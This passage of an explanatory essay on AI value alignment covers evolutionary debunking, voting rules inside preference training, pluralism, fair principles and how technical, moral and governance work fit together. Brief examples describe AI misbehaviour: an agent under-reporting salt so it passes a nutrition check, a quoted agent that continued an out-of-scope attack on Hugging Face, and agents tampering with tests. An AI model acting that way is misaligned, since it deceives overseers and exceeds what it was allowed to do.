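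The conflict between morality and law is harder to remove. Because laws are general rules, even good ones will sometimes forbid the morally best action. Whoever builds the agent has to decide whether it should obey the law in those cases. Baum leaves open whether there is always a correct answer once every kind of demand is considered.

### If evolution shaped our values

In Baum's story, people can recognise the correct moral theory when they find it. *Evolutionary debunking arguments* cast doubt on this. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) explains them with a thought experiment adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it, because the pill would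 have made you believe it either way. According to debunking arguments, natural selection worked like the pill, shaping our values because they helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce, whether or not they were true.

Some of these arguments target all moral values, while others target only a few, such as the desire for retribution or the belief that humans matter more than other animals. Dale and Saad call the arguments extremely controversial, but think they matter for alignment even if they are unsound. If an argument makes us less confident in a value, we have less reason to build that value into a powerful AI. A capable AI might also come across such an argument after training, find it convincing and abandon the values its designers gave it.

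A *moral realist* here is someone who believes that moral truths hold whatever anyone's attitudes are. The realist has to explain why evolution would have brought our beliefs anywhere near those truths. One answer is that survival is generally good, so creatures that evolved to value what helps them survive will be roughly right. But evolution would have made us think survival was good whether or not it was. A realist could instead give up the values that the evolutionary argument discredits and keep the rest, or reject any argument that discredits so many beliefs at once. Telling an AI to follow the true moral theory, whatever it is, doesn't avoid the problem, because choosing that instruction is also a moral judgement.

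An anti-realist can answer that moral truths depend on our attitudes, much as the rules of etiquette do. *Constructivists*, for example, think that moral truths are whatever a procedure such as careful reflection would produce from people's actual moral attitudes. On this view, if evolution had given us different attitudes, the moral truths would have been different too, so it is no coincidence that our attitudes match them.

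Dale and Saad doubt that this fully avoids the problem, because evolution may also have influenced the belief in constructivism. The procedure can also rule out particular values. If someone believes that wasting food is always wrong, but would drop this belief after learning how it evolved, the belief is mistaken by the constructivist's own standard.

Because this debate is unsettled, Dale and Saad recommend building AI systems that people can correct and that err towards changing their values too little in response to debunking arguments. A safe AI could become dangerous by responding badly to such an argument, whereas responding well would not be enough to make a dangerous AI safe. They also suggest giving power to a "parliament" of AIs with different outlooks, which could act only if most or all of them agreed. An argument that misled one member would then be less likely to mislead the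 whole group. They acknowledge that this would work badly for motorway driving, where doing nothing is also dangerous.

### Why not just do what the user asks?

Designers could try to avoid this problem by leaving morality to the user. Ana would tell the assistant what she wants, the assistant would do it, and she would be responsible for the result. Dale and Saad think there may be nothing wrong with this if the assistant can significantly affect only its user.

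But the rule is already a moral position. Taken literally, it protects other people only if the user cares about them. Baum gives the example of Peter, who asks his agent to book a table at his wife's favourite restaurant for their anniversary. The agent gets the table, but it may have done so by bribing the staff or threatening the shift manager. Peter might even approve of this, though the manager presumably would not.

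We could also require the agent to obey the law, but that means accepting lawmakers' judgements, including their omissions. Edelman and colleagues warn about trading bots that follow the letter of financial regulations while exploiting the spirit of market rules. We could forbid the agent to harm anyone, but then someone has to define harm. Peter's booking may leave another couple without a table, which few people would count as harm, but threatening the manager is clearly harmful.

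The rule also requires a decision about whose request counts. The supermarket that writes the assistant's system prompt may want something different from Ana, and Ana may want different things on Sunday and on Thursday. An engineer might make this decision without noticing, for example by letting the latest message override earlier ones, which favours what Ana wants on Thursday over what she wanted on Sunday.

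There is a good case for agents doing what users ask most of the time, because this respects users' right to run their own lives and makes it harder for companies to impose values on them. These are moral reasons, and they get weaker as an agent affects more people. Dale and Saad argue that an AI that could shape the whole future of humanity should not depend on one person's whims. Many agents will fall between that AI and the one handling Ana's dinner. They will act for families, companies or governments whose members disagree, and in those cases a fair way of deciding may matter as much as the decision itself.

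## What changes when an agent must serve many people?

An agent that affects several people can serve one of them in ways that harm the others. If Ana's assistant uses her cravings to sell her more crisps, it may be doing what the supermarket wants, but Ana is worse off.

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, call an agent *directly aligned* if it pursues goals consistent with those of its *operator* (whoever creates, runs and controls it). An agent is *socially aligned* if its goals are consistent with those of society and take into account the welfare of everyone it affects. Direct and social alignment can differ because of *externalities*, which are effects on people who did not agree to them and are not compensated.

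In one of their examples, Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people engaged on a social network. It succeeds, but it also makes users much more politically polarised. Mark finds out and carries on. His system is directly aligned but not socially aligned. If the polarisation had dismayed him, the system would not have been directly aligned either, because he would have left something he cared about out of its goal. Better engineering could help him in that case, but he has no reason to use it if he is content with the result.

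Operators can also harm people without knowing it. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) gives the example of facial analysis and medical diagnosis programs that tended to work worse for women and for people who were not white.

A socially aligned agent may still harm some people. When a company improves its product, its competitors lose customers, and most societies accept this because competition usually benefits consumers. A socially aligned agent would balance benefits and harms as society would, but this assumes that society has a view. Korinek and Balwit's ideal case is a society that can rank all the options and runs the AI itself. Since no real society can do this, they propose that agents respect the rankings on which nearly everyone agrees, for example that saving lives is better than not saving them. This leaves many choices open, and more in larger groups,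 since a country usually agrees on less than a club does.

### Why no voting rule is perfect

Suppose Ana, her partner and a friend are sharing one dinner. Ana ranks stew first, then fish, then pizza. Her partner ranks fish first, then pizza, then stew. Their friend ranks pizza first, then stew, then fish. Two of the three prefer stew to fish, two prefer fish to pizza, and two prefer pizza to stew. Whatever the assistant serves, a majority would rather have something else, even though each person's ranking makes sense. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785.

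The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that the difficulty is not peculiar to majority voting. *Arrow's theorem* concerns any rule that combines people's rankings of three or more options into a ranking for the group. No such rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It produces a complete and consistent group ranking, whatever rankings people hold.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking does too.
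- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always decide the result.

Groups can still make decisions, but any rule that uses only rankings has to give up at least one of the theorem's conditions. Majority voting between pairs gives up consistency, as the dinner shows. A rule that also considered how strongly people felt could avoid the theorem's limit, but someone would have to compare the strength of Ana's feelings with her partner's.

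### The voting rule inside preference training

Developers who train a model on many people's feedback are using a voting rule, whether or not they chose one. The reward model gives each answer a single score, so it has to turn people's disagreements into one ranking. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that ordinary preference learning ranks options by their *Borda count*. With three options, each option gets two points for every person who ranks it first, one for every person who ranks it second and none for last place.

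Suppose five colleagues at Ana's office share an assistant that orders one lunch for all of them. Three rank curry first, then pasta, then salad. The other two rank pasta first, then salad, then curry.

| Option | Points from the three | Points from the two | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curry (A) | 3 × 2 = 6 | 2 × 0 = 0 | 6 |
| Pasta (B) | 3 × 1 = 3 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 7 |
| Salad (C) | 3 × 0 = 0 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 |

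A majority prefers curry to pasta, and the same majority prefers curry to salad, but pasta has the highest score.

The reward model produces this order without being trained on anyone's full ranking. Its training data is many separate comparisons, in each of which a random colleague chooses between two random options. Curry wins 60 per cent of its comparisons with each of the others. Pasta wins 40 per cent against curry and 100 per cent against salad, for an average of 70 per cent. Salad averages 20 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until each option's average predicted win rate equals its average actual one. The best fit is about 1.24 for curry, 1.55 for pasta and 0 for salad. These scores imply that 58 per cent of people prefer pasta to curry, although only 40 per cent do. The error arises because no set of scores can fit all three comparisons exactly, and reducing it would make the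 fit to the others worse. An agent that tries to maximise its score will order pasta.

The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can score each option separately. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, found the same effect in a small language model, Google's Gemma 2 2B. They trained it on 2,048 simulated comparisons of colours by a population with the same pattern of preferences as Ana's colleagues. The majority preferred blue, but the trained model nearly always answered red, the equivalent of pasta. When the researchers removed green, which was nobody's first choice, the same training method produced blue. Including green had reversed the order of blue and red, which breaks Arrow's third condition.

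Pasta may still be a good choice for lunch, because nobody ranks it last, while two of the five rank curry last. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Borda count favours options that are acceptable to many people over options with narrower but stronger support. Critics object that this can favour bland answers, but people who eat together often want a compromise, and the majority's favourite isn't always fairer.

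The effect of near-duplicates is harder to defend. If the menu listed four almost identical curries, each would win an average of 54 per cent of its comparisons and pasta would win 52 per cent, so the assistant would order curry even though nobody's taste had changed. Language models can phrase one answer in many ways, so the result can depend on how many versions of it are in the training data. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but developers then have to define how similar answers must be to count as close.

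A comparison also doesn't record how much the choice matters to someone. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to university in the United States. Its developer asks users whether they want to hear about Pell Grants, which help students from low-income families. Suppose 80 per cent of users are well off and find the information slightly annoying, so they each lose 1 point of benefit, while the other 20 per cent each gain 20 points. Mentioning the grants would benefit the average user by 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 points. But four out of five users vote against it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from such comparisons. They also warn that giving more weight to strong feelings could be dangerous, because the people with the most extreme preferences would then have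 the most influence.

People who understand the rule can exploit it by lying about their preferences. If the three colleagues who like curry falsely rank pasta last, curry still scores 6, but salad rises to 5 and pasta falls to 4, so curry wins.

### Changing the rule

One alternative is a *maximal lottery*, which picks an option at random. Its probabilities are set so that no other option or mixture of options would beat it on average in a majority vote. If one option beats every other, the lottery always picks it, so Ana's colleagues would get curry. In the dinner with no majority winner, each dish would have a one-in-three chance. Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained another copy of Gemma with a method that approximates this rule. This copy nearly always chose blue, whether or not green was an option. When the simulated preferences formed a cycle, it chose each colour about a third of the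 time, while a model trained the ordinary way settled on one colour arbitrarily. These tests used one question with three possible answers, so they are little evidence of how a full-sized assistant would behave.

A maximal lottery would not help the students, because a majority would still vote against mentioning the grants. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) asked how much average satisfaction a training method can lose this way. Their measure, *distortion*, is the best achievable average satisfaction divided by the average satisfaction the trained model provides, so a perfect method would score 1.

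Suppose people choose an ideal answer over a worthless one 99 per cent of the time, and choose less reliably when two answers are closer in value. If each person makes only one comparison, every method has a distortion of about 2.3 or more in some cases, so no method can guarantee more than about 43 per cent of the achievable satisfaction. Nash learning from human feedback, which is based on maximal lotteries, reaches this limit. As people's choices become more reliable, the worst case for ordinary preference training becomes at least about twice as bad as the limit. It can be far worse when developers keep the model close to its starting version, as they usually do. Greater reliability can hurt because people make more errors when they care less, so their errors reveal how much they care.

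Developers can also collect better information. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the different kinds of preference in a population, but one is not. The time someone takes to choose can indicate how strongly they feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues instead had their reward model estimate a range of scores for each answer. They tested this on data that mixed judgements of helpfulness with judgements of harmlessness. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one in 25 per cent of tests designed to trick chatbots. Using the low end of the estimated range reduced this to 13 per cent, while accuracy on ordinary questions fell only from 68 to 66 per cent.

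An agent can sometimes give different people different answers. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, developed a method that does this based on which groups people belong to, even when the groups overlap. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison from each person for training. For the worst-served group, the average distortion was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. This means the best single choice for that group would have been 8 per cent better than what its members got, instead of 28 per cent better. Someone has to choose the groups in advance, and the method helps most when the people in a group have similar tastes. It can't help when everyone has to share one outcome, as when five colleagues order a single lunch together.

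A reward model may fail to follow even a sensible voting rule it is trained to learn. If everyone prefers one answer to another, the model should score the preferred answer higher. But reward models usually calculate scores from features that answers share, so changing how much a feature counts to fit many disputed comparisons can reverse one that everyone agrees on. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) studied cases in which the "voters" are written principles, such as being helpful and avoiding toxic language. Earlier work had shown that a simple reward model could prefer an answer that was both less helpful and more toxic. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that some more flexible models can make the same mistake. They also showed that, in an idealised setting, spreading the training comparisons evenly over all the ways answers can differ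 prevents it in simple models. Their proofs don't show how common such reversals are.

*Differential Voting* (2026) provides training objectives that correspond to several classical voting rules, so developers can choose a rule openly instead of inheriting one, but they still need a reason for their choice. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 points to everyone with one worth 3 points to half the people and 1 point to the rest. The averages are equal, but a rule that multiplies people's scores instead of adding them favours the first answer because it treats people more equally. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* that when methods combine groups' interests, the results depend strongly on which formula the developer picks.

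### Giving several answers

A model that only answers questions doesn't have to pick one view for everyone. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes two alternatives. A model with *Overton pluralism* presents all the reasonable views, while one with *steerable pluralism* adopts a particular perspective to suit the context, such as the user's culture. An earlier system for presenting several views combined a main model with models trained for different communities, which made it slow and complicated. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains a single small model to present them.

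The performance of a model that presents several views is easy to overestimate. Suppose people hold four defensible views on eating meat, and a model presents five views, three of which are among those four. Its *coverage* is 3/4 and its *validity* is 3/5. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends measuring both, because a model could raise its coverage just by listing more views, including some that nobody holds. Both scores also depend on who decided which views were defensible.

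This is harder for an agent that acts. Ana's assistant can explain every position on eating meat, but it then has to choose what to order.

### Looking for fair principles

Gabriel argues that developers should settle such disagreements by looking for principles that people can accept as fair, rather than by trying to find the true moral theory and build it into every agent. Even if someone found the true theory, evidence and argument probably wouldn't persuade everyone, so building it into powerful AI would mean imposing it on those who disagreed. Gabriel considers three ways to find fair principles.

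An *overlapping consensus* is an agreement on the same principle for different reasons. People may support human rights because they think life is sacred, see rights as part of a contract between citizens and the state, or believe that rights tend to reduce suffering. But the most widely accepted rights, such as the right not to be attacked, leave most of an agent's decisions open. Rights to food or health care would guide it more, but fewer people agree on them. Apparent agreement can also be shallow. Gabriel cites a review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines, which found that they were converging on five principles, including fairness and privacy. However, few of the guidelines came from Africa or from South and Central America, and their interpretations of the principles differed. For example, one person may think an AI system is fair if it treats everyone by the same rules, while another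 may also care about who ends up better off.

In the philosopher John Rawls's thought experiment, the *veil of ignorance*, people choose rules without knowing who they will be. Someone who might turn out to be a low-income student would probably want the chatbot to mention Pell Grants. Gabriel suggests that people behind the veil would probably want AI to be safe and, more tentatively, that they might want it to be open to human control and to benefit the worst off. That last suggestion depends on how people feel about risk. Suppose one rule gives each of three people 3 points, and another gives one person 2 points and the others 5 each. A cautious person might choose the first rule, while someone more willing to take a chance might choose the second for its higher average. And since nobody has actually chosen rules this way, people who dislike the result can object that they never agreed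 to it.

*Social choice* would combine people's actual views, by adding up their preferences or by having them discuss principles and vote. Voting can give rules a legitimacy that an imaginary agreement can't, and some developers have already asked members of the public to help write their models' rules. But Arrow's theorem applies to these votes too, and someone has to decide beforehand who can take part. People who aren't yet born and the animals Ana is worried about can't vote, and majorities have approved serious injustices.

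Gabriel thinks these approaches could be combined. People might vote on most rules, for example, while basic rights limited what a majority could decide. This would avoid some of the worst results, but it would still depend on a moral judgement, because fairness is itself a value. Someone who thinks killing animals is a grave wrong may accept that a vote in favour of meat was fair and still think an agent shouldn't order it. Fair principles require less agreement than a complete moral theory, but people still have to care enough about fairness to accept results they think are wrong.

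### When the organisation has the wrong goal

Most agents will work for organisations such as companies and governments, which already have ways of making decisions. Edelman and colleagues argue that an agent that faithfully serves an organisation will also pursue any flawed goals the organisation has.

In their main example, someone joins a social network because they want meaningful connection. The recommendation system can't observe connection, so it measures engagement, such as clicks and scrolling. The company counts daily active users, advertisers pay for views of their adverts, and investors look at quarterly revenue. At each step, a number replaces something people cared about more. If two people meet on the network, become friends and start spending their evenings together, they have found what they wanted, but the company has lost two daily users. An agent faithful to the company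 would try to win them back. Making it better at following instructions would not help, because the instructions leave out what the two friends wanted.

Public institutions can have the same problem. Edelman and colleagues give the example of schools under political pressure to raise test scores. Voters and parents then argue about how to raise them, and hardly anyone discusses whether schools should produce creative or well-rounded people. An AI tutor that faithfully served such a school system would spend its time on test practice. Elections and regulation can correct goals like these, but they take years or decades, while technology changes much faster.

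An agent that does what its operator wants will do the wrong thing if the operator wants the wrong thing, and this part of the argument needs little evidence. Whether organisations lose sight of what people value, and whether AI makes this worse, are empirical questions. Edelman and colleagues cite many studies that connect recommendation systems built for engagement with compulsive scrolling, political polarisation and worse mental health. These studies support their claim about social networks but are weaker evidence about hospitals, courts or supermarkets. The chain from connection to revenue is a simplified illustration, and they acknowledge that real institutions are not such neat hierarchies. Their warnings about AI-run companies that ruthlessly maximise profit are predictions.

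Organisations also have reasons to care about what people value. A social network that makes its users miserable may lose them, and Korinek and Balwit note that employees, customers and shareholders can pressure companies that behave badly. Revenue can therefore be a reasonable guide to what people value when they can tell that a product is bad for them and can easily leave, but it is a worse guide when the product is habit-forming or the harm falls on someone else.

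A better reason to expect AI to make the problem worse is that it reduces the work needed to pursue bad goals, which has limited the harm some of them do. Korinek and Balwit give the example of surveillance, which used to need so many people that governments watched only their most important targets. A law against mass surveillance would have been redundant. AI can now do much of this work cheaply, so such a law has become necessary even if governments' aims haven't changed.

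Edelman and colleagues want AI systems and institutions to use richer descriptions of what people value, including their reasons, so that nobody mistakes compulsive scrolling for connection. They admit that this approach is still mostly theoretical, with few working examples. LaCroix sees alignment as largely a question of governance. Korinek and Balwit recommend legal and social limits on AI systems themselves, as well as on the organisations that run them. Limits on the systems can be easier to enforce. It is hard to prove that a loan officer is biased, for example, but a regulator can test a lending program on thousands of applications. A regulator could likewise check whether Ana's assistant recommends more crisps to people who are trying to give them up.

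## Does alignment need technical, moral and social work together?

A regulator's check on crisps does some good only if someone has decided that assistants shouldn't push crisps on people who are trying to give them up. Supermarkets and customers also need a reason to accept that decision, and engineers have to be able to fix an assistant that fails the check. The argument that alignment needs technical, moral and social work together generalises from cases like this one:

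1. Every way of training an agent involves choosing whose judgements count and what to measure.
2. That choice is a moral one.
3. People disagree about it, so they need a procedure for making it that they can accept.
4. The result of a procedure makes no difference unless engineers can get the agent to follow it.

If all four premises are true, it seems that nobody can solve one part of the problem without the others.

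### Does the conclusion follow?

Training clearly involves such choices. An engineer who lets an agent learn from people still has to choose which people, and Gabriel asks whether the data should include the behaviour of plainly unethical people. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) finds that researchers rarely give a theoretical justification for their design choices. Managers, rather than engineers, make some of these choices. *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics* (2026) therefore argues that outsiders should be able to examine the organisational decisions behind a model as well as the model itself.

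The choice involves much more moral judgment for some systems than for others. LaCroix's example of a system that requires little is AlphaFold, which DeepMind built to predict the shapes of proteins. It has a clear measure of success, and few of the people it serves have conflicting aims. An agent that decides which patients to treat first is at the other extreme.

A company could respond to disagreement by imposing its own view instead of finding an acceptable procedure. The argument therefore also depends on the moral claim that imposing values on people is wrong, which Gabriel and Ghazavi make explicit. The last premise also has an exception, since a town that votes to keep agents out of its courts can carry out that decision without any alignment technique.

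Even with these repairs, the premises show only that a fully aligned agent needs all three parts, not that people have to work on them together. A car needs an engine and brakes, but separate teams can design them if the brake team knows how heavy and fast the car will be.

### Three agents that plan school lunches

Suppose Ana's town has an agent plan the lunches for its schools. We can test the argument by removing one part at a time.

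Suppose the technical part is missing. Parents, teachers and doctors have agreed, through a process that everyone accepts, that lunches should be healthy and safe for every child. Engineers then train the agent to raise the share of meals that pass an automatic nutrition check. It learns to enter less salt in the recipe database than the cooks really use, so the records improve while the children eat the same salty food as before. Real agents have also knowingly departed from people's intentions. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) quotes one of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. It recognised that the attack was out of scope, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue".

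An agent can reliably follow a vote without anyone asking whether the result is right. For example, each family might get one vote, and the majority might decide to save money by ending the separate meals for twelve children with coeliac disease, who become ill if they eat gluten. The agent would carry out the decision perfectly, and the twelve children would go hungry or get sick. Giving each family one vote is already a moral choice, but the outcome needs moral judgement too. Large surveys carry a similar risk. Gabriel and Ghazavi describe the Moral Machine experiment, which asked millions of people about life-and-death choices for self-driving cars. People tended to favour saving more lives, but in poorer countries they also tended to give more weight to the lives of people with higher status. An engineer who programmed a car to follow the results would have included that preference for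 status.

Finally, imagine that the social part is missing. The company that runs the agent believes it is wrong to kill animals for food, so it makes every lunch vegan without asking anyone. Suppose the company is right and the lunches are nutritious. Someone who cares only about outcomes may not see a problem, but parents have lost their say in what their children eat, and many will probably pack lunches with meat instead. Parents also can't correct the company if it is wrong about something else.

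This last case is the least conclusive. We can object to the vegan lunches only if we value people having a say for its own sake or doubt that the company could know it was right. That doubt is reasonable, since people in the past accepted serious injustices and, as Gabriel notes, we may be making similar mistakes now.

An agent with all three parts could still contribute to harm. If a thousand towns' agents switch to lentils in the same week, the price may jump even though each agent did what its town wanted. Großmann argues that aligned agents don't necessarily form an aligned group. In one experiment Großmann cites, researchers used models trained to follow the written principles Anthropic gives Claude. Groups of these models met business goals better than single models did, but their solutions were less ethical. Großmann acknowledges that no such study has shown that the individual models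 were perfectly aligned to begin with. Either way, the argument is only that the three parts are necessary, not that they are enough.

### Do training methods favour some values?

Technical and moral work may be hard to divide, because the way we build agents could affect which values we can give them. For this reason, Gabriel doubts what he calls the *simple thesis*, that engineers could build an agent that accepts any values and leave the choice of values until later.

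Reinforcement learning maximises total reward, so it resembles consequentialist moral theories, which judge actions by how good their results are. Utilitarianism, the best-known example, is the view that we should produce as much happiness as possible. Rights, by contrast, forbid certain actions even when those actions would do more good overall.

Suppose the lunch agent earns 1 point for each child who enjoys a meal and loses 1,000 points if it serves peanuts to an allergic child. If a peanut sauce would please 1,200 more children, the agent gains 200 points by serving it to everyone, including one child who is allergic. A penalty of a million points would prevent this, but enough happy diners could still outweigh the child's safety. An infinite penalty doesn't work either. Almost any kitchen has a tiny chance of contamination, so every dish would have an expected score of minus infinity,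 and the agent would have no reason to prefer the safest dish to the most dangerous one.

Engineers can add constraints that are separate from the reward. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) discusses a system that learned two policies for the video game Pac-Man, one to maximise the score and another to follow constraints learned from demonstrations, such as not eating ghosts. Other systems rank several values and maximise the highest before considering the next. *Metanormative Theory* objects that we have no principled basis for calling the Pac-Man constraints moral, since nothing in the design connects them to morality. That matters if we want to call the system a moral agent, but a constraint that protects an allergic child works equally well whether or not we call it moral. *Demanding and Designing Aligned Cognitive Architectures* (2021) supports Gabriel by showing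 that technical elements unrelated to reward may be the best way to meet certain moral demands.

Experiments with language models give Gabriel's claim mixed support. *MoralReason* (2025) used reinforcement learning to teach models to reason about dilemmas according to a particular moral theory. On dilemmas unlike those in training, the score for deontological ethics, which is based on duties and rules, rose by 0.45 to 0.66. Training also worked for utilitarianism but brought no improvement for virtue ethics, which asks what a person of good character would do. Designers can therefore reward a model for reasoning about duties, so maximising reward doesn't have to produce a consequentialist. However, giving a deontological answer to a dilemma is easier than never breaking a rule in practice. The result for virtue ethics fits the broader claim that a method can suit some theories better than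 others, although a different way of scoring virtue might have worked.

The choice of values can also affect the engineering. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) first trained a small language model only to be helpful. They wrote four sets of principles: consequentialist, deontological, virtue-based, and "subordinate", which told the model to obey and serve humans. They then trained each version of the model on 1,000 examples, half of which were safe answers revised to fit one set of principles. The harmful requests were of many kinds for some versions, and only about harassment or only about illegal acts for others.

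Even the narrow training made the models safer across a broad range of harms. But the four sets of principles ranked differently after narrow training than after broad training, so the set that works best on familiar requests may not work best on new ones. People choosing principles therefore have a technical reason to prefer some over others, regardless of their moral merits. The rankings may not hold for larger models.

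If nobody pays attention to these effects, people can settle moral questions by what is convenient. Gabriel and Ghazavi report that engineers have tended to prefer versions of utilitarianism because these theories seem to fit optimisation. McKinlay and colleagues add that AI guidelines too often describe values vaguely, which leaves developers to interpret them.

### Should the technical part come first?

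Paul Christiano, who led the experiment with pairs of video clips, thinks the technical problem of getting an AI to try to do what its operator wants deserves separate attention. *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (Christiano, 2018) calls an AI aligned with its operator if it is trying to do this, which is now known as *intent alignment*. An assistant that buys apples because it believes Ana likes them, when she prefers oranges, has made a mistake but is still aligned with her. It would be misaligned if it knew she wanted oranges and sold her crisps instead. Getting an AI to try to do the right thing is therefore a different problem from working out what the right thing is. Broader definitions of alignment include many problems that Christiano considers much less urgent and expects to need totally different techniques.

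There is a good case for starting with intent, because whatever principles a town chooses, it will need an agent that tries to follow them. Such an agent would also help with the remaining problems, for example by asking Ana about fruit when the answer matters enough to justify interrupting her. And people who disagree about school lunches can still agree, without a vote, that the worst failures are bad. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano gave the stereotypical example of an AI that wants lots of paperclips when humanity wants to flourish.

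However, Christiano accepts that "what the operator wants" is unclear, and counts clarifying it as part of the problem. This brings back some of the moral questions, such as whether Ana wants what she says on Sunday or what she grabs on Thursday. The definition also leaves open whether the operator should be Ana or the supermarket. Christiano could fairly reply that this is a different problem, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about which to work on first. But a technique that makes agents more obedient helps whoever controls them as soon as it works, so if we put off deciding whom agents should obey, today's operators will decide for us.

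Technical work also depends on people being willing to pay for it. *Sociotechnical AI safety*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, points out that measures such as keeping a person in the loop can be very expensive. Everyone benefits when a developer prevents a catastrophe, but the developer bears the cost, so it has too little reason to invest, and a solution could go unused even if one exists.

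### Is alignment mainly a matter of governance?

LaCroix draws on economics, where a *principal* is someone who delegates a task, as a homeowner does when hiring a builder. Delegating to an AI can go wrong along three axes. The *objectives* axis concerns how well the system's formal goal matches what the principal wants. The *information* axis concerns whether people can see and check what the system does. The *principals* axis concerns whose aims count, which may include people who are affected by the system but have no part in building or using it.

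Progress on one axis doesn't guarantee progress on the others. The lunch agent could have a perfect goal, but if only the company knows how the agent picks suppliers, parents can't tell whether it is pursuing that goal. LaCroix argues that the familiar division into technical and moral problems covers mainly the objectives axis, since the problems are how to encode a goal and which goal to choose. Good answers to both still wouldn't address secrecy or power.

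Predictive policing shows how problems on the three axes can reinforce one another. A program meant to predict crime learns from arrest records, which mainly show where the police have been active. It sends more officers to the same neighbourhoods, they make more arrests, and the new records appear to confirm its predictions. The residents suffer most from the error but have the least access to the program and the least power to change it.

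LaCroix expects these problems to grow as systems become more general, are used in more places and affect a wider range of people. Perfect alignment for everyone then becomes impossible, so institutions have to keep deciding whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and with what trade-offs. Agreeing on a fair procedure helps with the principals axis, but the goal may still be poorly specified and the system too opaque to check. Großmann adds that people would first have to agree on what makes a procedure fair.

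This is a strong case that engineers can't align AI agents alone, but not that governance is the main part of the work. A regulator can order a company to publish its data, but it can't obtain an explanation of a neural network's decision if nobody has one. LaCroix also argues that nobody can measure misalignment precisely when the aim is complex. If we could measure the gap between a formal goal and the real aim, we could use it to write a better goal. But regulators often don't need a precise measurement. An inspector can recognise a bad lunch without a formula for a good one, and better technical methods would help her find bad lunches sooner.

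### Would tools be better than agents?

Perhaps we shouldn't ask an agent to resolve conflicts between people's values at all. Bruiger (2021), in *The Value Alignment Problem*, objects that alignment "proposes to substitute a technical project for a social one". Bruiger would prefer people to work on settling their conflicts themselves, using limited software tools that are each built for a particular task and can't freely self-improve.

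The town could use a program that calculates the cost and nutrients of any menu, instead of an agent that plans lunches. A committee would propose the menus, argue about meat and answer to parents at the next election. The program wouldn't have to decide whether to serve meat, and someone would probably notice a strange menu before any child ate it. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) similarly warns that safety risks increase as people give up control to a system.

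An AI built as a tool could still be very capable. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that AI is dangerous when it combines intelligence, the means to act and the pursuit of goals. It proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict things without pursuing goals of its own.

The difficulty is that people want AI to get things done. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) contrasts an instruction such as "send this email" with an outcome such as "increase customer satisfaction", and argues that selection pressures favour systems that pursue outcomes. The lunch committee may get tired of approving every delivery and ask the program to handle the orders. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) suggests separating the part of a system that acts from the predictor, which has to stay honest. The system could search databases or run code under audited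 rules, but its training would not reward the predictor for using those actions to influence the world. The proposal doesn't yet include a design for a full agent.

Tools can also favour some people over others, even if they have no goals. Gabriel and Ghazavi cite Langdon Winner's account of low bridges in New York that limited public transport from poorer, mostly non-white neighbourhoods to more affluent public spaces. A menu program that reports cost and calories but not animal suffering would also influence the committee. Bruiger is right that no training method will end the parents' disagreement, and a tool leaves more of the decision to people who can be held to account. But if competitors gain an advantage by using agents, keeping to tools will take more social work, because it will require rules that people accept and someone enforces.

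### Where the work can be separated

Some of the links between the three parts are logical, so better technology can't remove them. Others are practical and could weaken.

| Link | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment needs a target | Logical | "Aligned" has no definite meaning until someone specifies with what |
| Justifying the target needs a moral premise | Logical | Facts about what people want don't supply one |
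| Disagreement calls for an acceptable procedure | Logical only if imposing values is wrong | Otherwise, whoever controls the agent could just choose |
| Decisions about how an agent behaves need technical control | Logical for any agent people build | A decision has no effect if the agent doesn't follow it |
| The training method limits the choice of values | Practical | Better methods could make more values possible |
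| Safety work depends on laws and incentives | Practical | Developers could pay for it anyway, but often have too little reason to |

Researchers can do a lot of the work separately. Someone studying why agents tamper with tests doesn't need a theory of justice, because hardly anyone wants agents to do that. Philosophers can ask when an adaptive preference deserves weight without knowing how to train a neural network, and economists can compare voting rules on paper.

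The work is much harder to separate when one decision has technical, moral and social effects. Such decisions include choosing the people who rate a model's answers, turning their ratings into a reward, writing the model's principles and deciding what an auditor may see. An engineer who makes these decisions alone makes them for everyone the agent affects, while a committee without engineers may demand something no training method can achieve. The town will also have to revisit its decisions about lunch, because next year's pupils will include children whose parents had no vote.

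## What happens if an agent's goals stay fixed while people change?

If the town never revisits its decisions about lunch, how much that matters depends on how far and how fast people's values change, and on whether the agent slows that change.

### How much values change

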